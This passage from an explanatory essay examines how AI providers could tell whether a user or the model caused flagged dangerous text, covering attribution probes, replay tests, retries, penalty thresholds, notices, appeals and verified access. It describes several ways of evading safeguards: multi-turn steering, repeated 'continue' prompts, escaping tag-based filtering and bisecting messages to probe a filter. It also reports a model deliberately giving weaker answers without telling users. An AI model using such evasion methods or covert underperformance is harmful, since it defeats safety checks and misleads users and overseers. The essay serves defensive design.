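Replaying every conversation would be slow, so Subramanian and colleagues trained a model, MTAG-Probe, to predict the result from the transcript alone. An encoder called ModernBERT converts each message into a list of numbers. A smaller network then combines these lists, using the order of the messages and who wrote each one. The model outputs the probability that the conversation is unsafe, a score for each user message, and a score for each word the user wrote. Assistant messages can affect these scores but don't get scores themselves.

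The researchers compared MTAG-Probe with two simpler methods. They asked the model that had written the replies which user messages were responsible, and they asked an AI safety judge the same question. Both methods gave usable answers for 250 conversations.

| Method | F1 for identifying user messages | First choice correct | False attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 63.6 | 85.0% | 28.7% |
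| The model that wrote the replies | 35.6 | 59.0% | 99.3% |
| AI safety judge | 39.5 | 83.0% | 94.7% |

The "false attribution" percentage is based on the 150 of the 250 conversations in which the researchers had no evidence against any user message. It is the share of those 150 in which a method named at least one user message anyway. MTAG-Probe did so in 43, the model that wrote the replies in 149, and the judge in 142. At least 85 of the 150 conversations were harmless, so the figures don't show how often each method wrongly attributes dangerous text to an innocent user.

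They do show that the two simpler methods almost never answered "none". When one of the messages was responsible, the AI judge's first choice was nearly as good as MTAG-Probe's. But if a provider asked an AI judge which of the novelist's messages led to the poison speech, the judge would probably name one even if none was responsible.

MTAG-Probe is also unreliable on innocent users. It flagged a user message in 42.2% of the 587 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. These conversations probably resemble a thriller writer's chats more than the attacks do. A simple list of risky words raised a false alarm in slightly fewer, 37.1%. On a larger test group, rewording users' messages without changing their meaning lowered MTAG-Probe's F1 from 61.9 to 46.9, so two people could ask for the same thing and get different results.

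Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether the words MTAG-Probe scored highest affected the model's replies. They deleted the highest-scoring 15% of the user's words and had the model write its replies again. Among conversations whose final reply was still unsafe when replayed unedited, this made 84.3% of final replies safe, compared with 49.5% when the same number of random words were deleted. The words MTAG-Probe found therefore had a real effect, but deleting random words had more than half as large an effect.

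### Why MTAG-Probe can't identify the model as the source

MTAG-Probe could identify one of the novelist's messages or none. A result of "none" would help her, but it wouldn't show that the model introduced the poison. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out cases in which earlier assistant replies, retrieved documents or tool results contributed to the harm.

Their data leaves out the novelist's situation too. They kept a harmless user's conversation only if the model's replies also stayed harmless. For the harder test they created 600 such conversations and kept 587. The 13 they dropped may have included the case she needs a test for, in which an innocent user's model wrote something dangerous.

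The neutral replacement also makes it too easy to blame her. Suppose her scene scores 0.90. If the tester replaces her request with one for a summary of the discussion, the model writes no scene and the score falls to about zero. Δ is then about 0.90, which counts as strong evidence against her, although she never asked for chemistry. Almost any request would fail this test, because the model's reply depends on what the user requests. A fairer replacement would still ask for the scene and change only the part that might have prompted the procedure.

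*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) allows more possible causes. Its benchmark contains more than 1,300 records of AI agents at work, each with one main cause, which can be a system instruction, a user message, an earlier assistant reply, a memory or a tool result. But the cause has to come before the behaviour it explains. Only the system instructions and the novelist's request came before her scene, so this scheme would have to attribute the procedure to one of them even if the model had added it unprompted.

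*AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against hidden instructions in outside content, has a similar gap. It sorts an agent's actions into those that the user's task supports and those that outside content caused, with no category for actions the model takes on its own initiative.

### Replaying the same request 20 times

In a two-sided test, the provider would also replay the user's messages unchanged several times and count how often the flagged content returns. It would then change the suspect part of the request, replay the conversation the same number of times, and compare the counts.

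The two counts correspond to two standard ideas about causes. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines a cause as sufficient if its presence alone always leads to the outcome, and necessary if the outcome would not occur without it. Language models are random enough that a provider would usually find a cause sufficient or necessary only to some degree.

Here are some invented results for the novelist, with 20 replays of each version.

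| Harmful replies to her messages as written | Harmful replies after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0 in 20 | The model occasionally adds the procedure, and she was unlucky |
| 18 in 20 | 1 in 20 | The part that the provider changed invited the procedure |
| 18 in 20 | 17 in 20 | The model, or something else in its input, tends to add the procedure to scenes like this |

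The first result would fit her actual request, which mentions suspense and a poisoning but no method. A provider might see the second result if she had written "make the chemistry real enough to follow" and the provider removed that sentence. That result would be good evidence that her wording caused the detail.

The third result shows why 18 in 20 isn't enough to blame her. If a plain request for a poisoning scene produces the procedure almost as often, the model may tend to add detail that users didn't ask for. The app developer's instructions could also be the cause. The provider could check this by replaying the scene without them.

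One replay would be weak evidence. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each with different random settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. One request got three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones, so a single replay could have produced any of these results.

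Twenty replays leave some uncertainty too. If the harmful content returns in one of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 24%. If it returns in 18, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Twenty replays are enough to distinguish 1 return from 18, but not 1 from 4. Even if the content never returns, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

Reproducing a very rare reply takes far more samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that drawing 10,000 replies to each harmful query, instead of one, increased the number of queries with at least one harmful reply by 6 to 60 times. A service with millions of users will sometimes produce dangerous text that 20 replays don't reproduce, so the provider shouldn't conclude from failed replays that the user tampered with the conversation.

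### Existing replay tools

Researchers have already built many of the parts for a two-sided test, mostly to find out why AI agents fail at tasks. Shah's Causal Agent Replay comes closest to such a test. It takes a recorded run, reruns one decision many times with the same model, and reports how often the bad outcome returns, with confidence intervals.

Repeating an early decision changes everything that follows, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Shah therefore identifies the cause as the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. The software also lets a tester edit the history, so the tester could in principle compare versions of a user's request. But Shah validated the software only on small artificial examples with known causes.

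Restarting a run can itself change the result. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) correct for this with a placebo. They replace one action in a failed office task and let the agent continue five times, then restart it five times with its original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the replacement. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead holds a step responsible if at least one replacement turns failure into success, so its findings are more likely to be due to chance.

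In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) test how an assistant's earlier replies affect its final answer. Their method, Turn Surgery, replaces one earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and replays the user's recorded messages. They applied it to 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, at least one of these replacements improved the final answer.

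A model's own words can therefore contribute to a later failure, which MTAG-Probe cannot report. The study used tasks such as mathematics and coding, though, so it doesn't show how often this happens with dangerous text. The effects were also somewhat unstable. Li and colleagues tested 60 of the largest effects three times each, and only 43 went in the same direction every time, even with the models' randomness set to zero.

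OpenAI replays conversations on a much larger scale. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an analysis of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, in which the company had new models write the next reply to estimate how often they would misbehave. Because this measures a model's general habits, it can't establish any one user's responsibility. But similar software could show how often a model adds working procedures to ordinary thriller requests, which would help interpret the novelist's figure of 18 in 20.

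None of these projects combines these methods to determine whether a user or a model caused a flagged passage. A provider that did so would first have to make sure its replays matched the original service. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved copies of 24 software states. The copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copies did not include the random number generator's position.

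OpenAI had a similar problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4 would misuse a browser tool as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations. The actual figure was 35.2, and they attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay and the live service. With an error that large, a replay could make the novelist's scene look rare even if the live model wrote such scenes regularly.

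### When each message looks innocent

If providers excused users for everything the model wrote, someone could obtain a dangerous procedure through a series of innocent-looking messages and keep their account.

The results from MTAG-Bench suggest that this is a serious objection, because a check of the final request alone would miss most of what mattered. Subramanian and colleagues deleted words from unsafe conversations and found that MTAG-Probe's verdict changed to safe in 2.2% of cases when they edited only the last user message, and in 35.7% when they edited only earlier ones.

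Replay can expose some steering, because the tester can change several messages together. Suppose two messages lead to harmful text in 18 of 20 replays when both are present, and never when either is missing. Replacing either one lowers the rate from 0.9 to 0, so adding their separate effects gives 1.8, twice the real total. Shah uses the Shapley value in such cases, which averages what each part contributes over every order in which the parts could be added, so each message gets 0.45. The test can show that the pair caused the harm even though neither message looks suspicious.

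The count can't show why the user sent the messages, because a novelist and a poisoner could send identical messages and get identical counts. To tell them apart, a provider would need other evidence, such as what else the user had asked for.

A replay can also make a guilty user look innocent. Someone steering a model adapts each message to the previous reply. The replies may differ in a replay, so the recorded messages may no longer fit, and the harmful text may not return. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method. The tester could instead keep the whole history and regenerate only the flagged reply, but that history includes the model's earlier words.

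Suppose the harmful text reappears in 2 of 20 replays from the beginning of the conversation and in 18 of 20 from the last message. Something in the middle of the conversation made the text more likely. A reviewer would have to read that part to see whether the user had pushed for the procedure or the model had produced part of it without being asked.

A low count should therefore weaken the case against a user but not close it, and the provider can learn more from the rest of the account. If a model adds a procedure in one of every 20 ordinary thriller chats, a single flag means little. If five of a user's six chats contained one, chance would be a very poor explanation, since the probability would be less than one in 500,000 if the chats were independent. But five in 100 chats is the number expected by chance, so the provider has to count the unflagged chats as well.

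The provider can also still block a working procedure without penalising anyone, so the objection is weaker than it first appears.

### Cost and privacy

Replaying the novelist's scene forty times on Fable 5.2 would cost $20.80 at 52 cents per uncached run, or less with caching. Doing this for every ban appeal Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would cost about $8.3 million, though many of the bans probably had nothing to do with flagged text.

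Longer conversations take more computation to replay. Suppose a chat has nine user messages, and the provider runs 20 unedited replays, plus 20 for each message that replace it and continue from there. The model has to write 1,080 replies. Replaying conversations therefore makes more sense when a serious penalty depends on the result than for every flag.

Replaying dangerous conversations also creates more dangerous text. If the supervisor's steps work, a result of 18 in 20 leaves the provider with 18 more usable procedures, which it must store securely or delete.

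The test would also require the provider to keep and process everything the model read, which could include the novelist's unpublished chapters, files and memory notes. For OpenAI's large study, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow their data to improve the company's models, and removed identifying information first. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attachments.

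Those restrictions would exclude the novelist if she had uploaded her chapters or used another company's writing app. A test meant to clear her also can't be fully anonymous, because the provider has to connect the result to her account. The provider could ask her permission before running the replays, and she might well agree if the alternative was a ban.

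## Designs that limit the harm of a wrong flag

Providers can't replay a conversation for every flag, but designs that need fewer resources can stop many wrong flags from becoming penalties, or keep the bad text from reaching the user. Companies already use some of these designs but have published very little about how well they work.

### Separate records for each author

A provider could record who wrote each flagged passage and, by default, count only the user's own text towards penalties. If the model wrote the supervisor's speech, the safeguard would still stop it, but the flag would go on the model's record instead of the novelist's. A dangerous search result would go on a third record, for tools. Safety identifiers already let OpenAI direct a penalty at one end user, and recording authorship would also show whether that person wrote the flagged words.

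The provider would also record when each passage first appeared. If the novelist's app resent the speech with ten later messages, the provider would trace all 11 flags to one passage the model wrote and count none of them against her account.

Role labels don't reliably show which text a model wrote, because developers can write "assistant" messages by hand. The provider could store a hash of every paragraph its models generate and compare returning text with those hashes. A match would show that one of its models had produced the paragraph, and the provider would treat "assistant" text without a match as being of unknown origin.

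Some tools already do part of this. AWS's *Concepts* describes a check in Bedrock, Amazon's service for developers who use AI models. The developer labels each message as system, user or assistant, and the check returns scores without blocking anything. It gives the exact location of personal information, but for harm categories such as violence it returns only a severity score. A developer could find the source of a high score by submitting each message separately, though the check would then score each one without its context. The check also has no label for tool output, so a search result has to go under one of the three labels.

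OpenAI can return separate moderation results for the input and the output with each reply. When the model wrote the novelist's scene, her request would pass and the output would be flagged. On the next turn, the scene would be part of the input, so the developer would have to keep the earlier result to know that the model wrote the scene.

Both tools help developers enforce their own rules. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule that limits its own penalties to text the user wrote.

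A provider might reasonably worry that such a rule would hide real misuse. Someone could type "continue" until the model produced a dangerous procedure, and every harmful word would be recorded as the model's. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes a feature with a similar weakness. Developers can tag the parts of a prompt that the safeguard should check, and AWS suggests that they may need to check only the current user message if the safeguard has already evaluated the history. This saves money and would stop old replies from triggering new flags. But the safeguard ignores everything outside the tags, so in this example it would check only the word "continue". AWS also recommends a new random tag name for every request, because a user who knew the name could close the tag and put harmful text after it.

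The provider can avoid this problem by checking the whole transcript when it decides whether to block a reply, and considering who wrote the flagged text only when it decides whether to penalise someone. A human should still review repeated flags on the model's text, in case the user is steering the model. The default would mainly protect people with one or two unexplained flags, like the novelist.

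### Discarding a bad reply and trying again

If a provider checks each reply before sending it, it can discard a bad one and have the model write another. AI Dungeon now does roughly this. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* explains that the game generates several possible responses to each input, so it can deliver another if one fails the filter. The filter is meant to stop content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. If no response passes, the player sees a message explaining what happened and suggesting ways to continue the story.

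Triggering the filter has no consequences for the player, and nobody at Latitude reviews the case. Private play therefore can't lead to wrongful bans like those of 2021, though a player who deliberately seeks forbidden content can keep trying. That may be acceptable for a game with one narrow filter, but it would be much riskier for an assistant that could help someone make a weapon. Latitude claims on AI Dungeon's help site that players now "rarely have issues" with the filters, but it gives no figures.

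Trying again helps most when the model produces the bad text only occasionally. Suppose 1 in 20 replies to the novelist's request contains a poison procedure, and the filter blocks every one that does. If the replies are independent, the chance that it blocks three in a row is 1 in 8,000, so she almost always gets her scene. If someone asks for the procedure and 18 in 20 replies contain it, the filter blocks all three 73% of the time.

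Real filters miss things, and each retry gives dangerous text another chance to get through. Suppose the filter misses 10% of dangerous replies.

| Request | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply is dangerous | 10% chance that the user receives one | 27% |
| 1 in 20 replies is dangerous | 0.50% | 0.52% |

The extra attempts barely change the risk from the novelist's request, but they nearly triple the risk from someone determined to get the procedure. A sensible compromise would be to allow one retry for most requests and none when the request itself looks suspicious.

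Generating a second reply only after a flag adds very little to the average cost, whereas generating several replies every time is expensive. A full scene on Fable 5.2 costs 52 cents with nothing cached, so if 0.05% of scenes needed a complete second attempt, the average cost would rise by about 0.03 cents.

The delay is a bigger problem. The novelist would see nothing until her scene was finished and checked, or she would see part of it appear and then vanish. Developers who use OpenAI's moderation scores face the same choice, because the scores for a streamed reply arrive only after the reply is complete.

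Claude Code's single automatic retry is a limited version of this design. But Anthropic warns developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal, presumably because the request or the conversation history often caused the first one. In those cases, a fallback model is more likely to help than a retry.

#### Removing the passage from the history

After discarding a passage, the app should also remove it from the conversation, as Anthropic recommends, so it can't trigger more flags. Anthropic's API could do this itself for streamed fallback replies, as it already does for unstreamed ones, though the user would see some text disappear.

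Ideally, the software would remove only the dangerous passage. The novelist could keep the chemist's walk through the laboratory, and the model would rewrite the scene from the moment the supervisor starts to speak. The safeguard would have to find where the problem begins, which may be well before the word that triggered the filter.

Deleting the passage everywhere would destroy the evidence that the model wrote it. The provider could instead remove it from what the model reads and keep a restricted copy, labelled as the model's writing, until the appeal period ends. The novelist would have less privacy, because their unpublished fiction would stay in storage longer.

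### A higher threshold for penalties than for blocking

A wrongly stopped reply delays the novelist by a few minutes, but a wrongful ban could lock her out of her work for months. It therefore makes sense to stop a reply on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence, including a human review, before penalising anyone.

In an invented example, a classifier scores the replies in a million exchanges, and 850 replies, each to a different user, score at least 0.6.

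| Score | Dangerous, and the user sought it | Dangerous, but the user didn't seek it | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.95 | 100 | 30 | 470 |
| Above 0.95 | 200 | 20 | 30 |

The provider could use the same threshold for stopping replies and for sending them to a reviewer, or it could stop replies at a score of 0.6 and send only those above 0.95 to a reviewer. Suppose the reviewers see 50 innocent users and 200 guilty ones, and they clear 45 of the innocent users but mistakenly clear 10 of the guilty ones.

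| Rule | Dangerous replies stopped | Harmless replies stopped | Innocent users penalised | Guilty users penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block and penalise at 0.6 | 350 | 500 | 550 | 300 |
| Block and penalise above 0.95 | 220 | 30 | 50 | 200 |
| Block at 0.6, review above 0.95 | 350 | 500 | 5 | 190 |

The split stops as many dangerous replies as the strictest rule but penalises 545 fewer innocent people. The 250 reviews would take about 21 hours at five minutes each.

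This design still stops 500 harmless replies, so it doesn't help someone whose work keeps getting interrupted. It also lets 110 people who sought dangerous text avoid a penalty, although the safeguard stops the replies to them. Some of them will try again. The provider could catch more of them by also reviewing users with several separate incidents scored between 0.6 and 0.95.

Raising the threshold wouldn't be enough without the review, because the assistant's working poison procedure could score 0.99 even though the novelist never asked for it.

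OpenAI partly works this way. It requires high confidence before it blocks a safety identifier, and its staff review suspected cybersecurity misuse before limiting an end user's access. It also advises developers to treat moderation scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block, and suggests using them to send cases to human reviewers. But OpenAI hasn't published its own thresholds or how often its reviewers overrule the software, so outsiders can't fill in the table with real figures.

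Gao and colleagues suggest that when a safeguard is likely to be wrong, the service should start by masking the content, issuing a warning or producing a modified version instead of blocking the content completely. For the novelist, a modified version could be a scene in which the supervisor confesses without explaining his method. Masking would be less suitable for a working weapon procedure if the user could click to reveal it.

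### Notices that identify the passage and its author

A useful notice would tell the novelist which passage caused the block, who wrote it, and whether it affects her account. For instance:

*A safety check stopped this scene during the supervisor's speech. The assistant wrote that passage. This does not count against your account.*

She would then know her own request wasn't the problem, and could ask for the scene again without the supervisor's explanation. The last sentence matters because people worry about penalties they can't see. One user in Gao and colleagues' study complained that each bad prompt counted towards "a hidden 'ban' counter".

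Current notices are much vaguer. On Anthropic's API, a refusal usually includes a policy area and a short explanation. Anthropic's documentation gives the example "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm," and uses the same wording in an example where the model has already started to reply. If the novelist's app displayed a sentence like that after the model introduced the poison, she would naturally blame her own request.

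Gao and colleagues recommend telling users at which stage the block happened and which rule it may have involved. This would help users distinguish a problem in their prompt from something the model added by chance. Identifying the flagged passage and who wrote it would tell them more, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to do that for ordinary text.

It should be technically possible to send flagged users a notice that states whether they or the assistant wrote the passage that triggered the flag. A classifier that scores each token can show roughly where the score rose, and the provider can check its records to see who wrote that part. The notice would have to refer to the passage without repeating it, since repeating it would give the user the text that the safeguard had just withheld. If the classifier scored the request and reply together, the notice should also state that the source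 is uncertain.

#### Probing the filter

Detailed notices also help people trying to get past a safeguard. If one paragraph in a 16-paragraph message triggers a filter, an attacker can find it in four attempts by testing half of the remaining text each time. A notice that identifies the paragraph makes those attempts unnecessary, so the provider loses several chances to detect the probing.

Anthropic had to weigh a similar risk when it released Fable 5. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the company had disclosed deep in a 319-page document that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

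Researchers and developers objected strongly, and Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible a day after the release. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding it: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". The company said hidden safeguards could be narrower, with very few false positives, and allow a faster release, but it called hiding this one "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why.

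That dispute was about whether to reveal a block at all, so it doesn't settle how much detail to give. But a hidden safeguard is particularly bad for someone it affects by mistake, because they may rely on the weaker answer and won't know there is anything to complain about.

Naming the author and the stage would give an attacker very little help. Naming the flagged passage would help an attacker more, so the provider could identify it for most subjects but withhold it for biological and chemical weapons. Even when it withholds the passage, the provider could tell the novelist that the assistant wrote the flagged text and that her account is unaffected.

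### Appeals based on the labelled transcript

If a provider penalises the novelist, the person reviewing her appeal should see the conversation with every passage labelled by author. The display should highlight the flagged text and show where it first appeared. For a serious penalty, the reviewer could also order a counterfactual replay.

Users currently have to do much of the explaining when they appeal. OpenAI asks users who appeal a warning or account closure for their account details, relevant information about their activity and why they think the decision was wrong. Its instructions don't mention giving users a copy of the flagged passage or a transcript, so a user who had seen only a general warning would have to guess what to defend.

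When a clearly harmless or authorised request is repeatedly blocked, OpenAI asks the user to send support the exact safety message, the model, the time, a short description of the task and, if available, a request ID. The ID should let staff find the right event without relying on the user's memory. Anthropic offers a feedback button for wrongly blocked Fable requests. It uses these reports to improve the safeguards, but doesn't promise a decision on the individual case.

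Software reviews some appeals. A Midjourney user in Gao and colleagues' study appealed a blocked prompt and received a message that the service's "AI moderator" thought the prompt probably broke the rules. Software may repeat the original filter's mistake, but so could a person who saw only an unlabelled summary.

Labels take little work to add if the provider already keeps records by author, but the review takes time and reduces the user's privacy. The reviewer could start with the flagged passage and the messages just before it, then ask the novelist's permission to read her earlier chapters if they seemed relevant. Latitude doesn't penalise private play, so it has no reason to read a player's private story for an appeal.

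A provider could test whether author labels help by giving reviewers conversations in which the cause of the dangerous text is already known, and showing the labels to only half of the reviewers. If the labels worked, the reviewers who saw them would blame fewer innocent users without clearing more guilty ones. No provider appears to have published such a test.

### Verified access for professionals

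Some people need material that a safeguard is meant to block. A security researcher may have to examine malware, for example, and a better notice won't help her do it. Providers can instead verify who she is and what she does, then loosen the safeguards for her account.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026, covering Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, a model with stronger cybersecurity abilities.

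| Level | Who can apply |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only, after an in-depth review in collaboration with the US government |

Applicants describe their security work and confirm that they have the required protections. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days with a decision or a request for more information. Approved users still have to follow Anthropic's usage policy, and the company can narrow or withdraw their access.

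Looser safeguards make a verified account more valuable to thieves, so Anthropic requires extra account security. Users with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant login methods. The programme also normally requires Anthropic to keep data and allow human review of automated flags, so customers give up some privacy in return for fewer interruptions.

OpenAI launched its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It began with automated identity checks for individuals and limited partnerships for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April, OpenAI added a model that refuses legitimate security work less often and can help analyse software when the source code isn't available. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported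 that the company planned to expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

Neither programme automatically helps the customers of an approved company. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* limits access to approved internal users and work. Anthropic accepts separate applications from companies whose staff use Claude to do security work for clients, but doesn't yet review applications for products that customers use themselves. So a small business that relies on another company's security scanner could still have harmless requests blocked.

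#### People without institutions

Verification tends to favour people whose employers can vouch for them. People who apply to Anthropic as individuals can get only the lowest level of access, however skilled they are. Anthropic may also turn down organisations whose work it can't confirm, whose country's legal environment is a concern, or whose customers are mainly military or police. These restrictions address understandable security concerns, but they also exclude some people who would use the access well.

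Scientists face similar barriers. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a team subscription plan for which applicants must lead research, or hold an equivalent position, at an academic or nonprofit institution. The plan doesn't offer looser safeguards, but if Anthropic used the same test to decide who gets them for biology, independent researchers and people at small companies would be excluded.

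OpenAI's identity checks for individuals are more open, but they don't help people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Gao and colleagues suggest letting users with a good record adjust some filters for particular tasks. This wouldn't require an employer, but a patient attacker could build a good record, and an innocent user could lose hers because of wrong flags.

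Verification would do little for the novelist. She has no professional need for poison instructions, and confirming her identity wouldn't show whether she had asked for them. Verification can reduce interruptions for specialists, but a provider still needs fair records and penalties for everyone else.

### Which design fixes which failure

In this table, "proposed" means that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has described using the design in full.

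| Design | Failure it fixes | Current use | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records by author | Text from the model or a tool counts against the user | Developer tools from OpenAI and Amazon do part of this; penalties based only on the user's text are proposed | Some guards that rate each side score well in tests, but there are no figures on penalties |
| Regenerating a bad reply | The model occasionally adds something dangerous to a harmless request | Deployed in AI Dungeon | Latitude reports few problems but gives no figures |
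| Cleaning the history | One passage triggers flags on later turns | Anthropic recommends it to developers | No published measurements |
| Separate thresholds and human review | A weak or mistaken flag leads to a penalty | Partly deployed at OpenAI | No published error rates |
| Notices naming the passage and author | The user can't tell what caused the block | Proposed; Anthropic's API names a policy area | Users complain about vague notices, but nobody appears to have tested this kind |
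| Appeals with a labelled transcript | A reviewer blames the user for the model's words | Proposed | No published measurements |
| Verified access | Safeguards block legitimate specialist work | Deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI for cybersecurity | No published figures on how many wrong flags it prevents |
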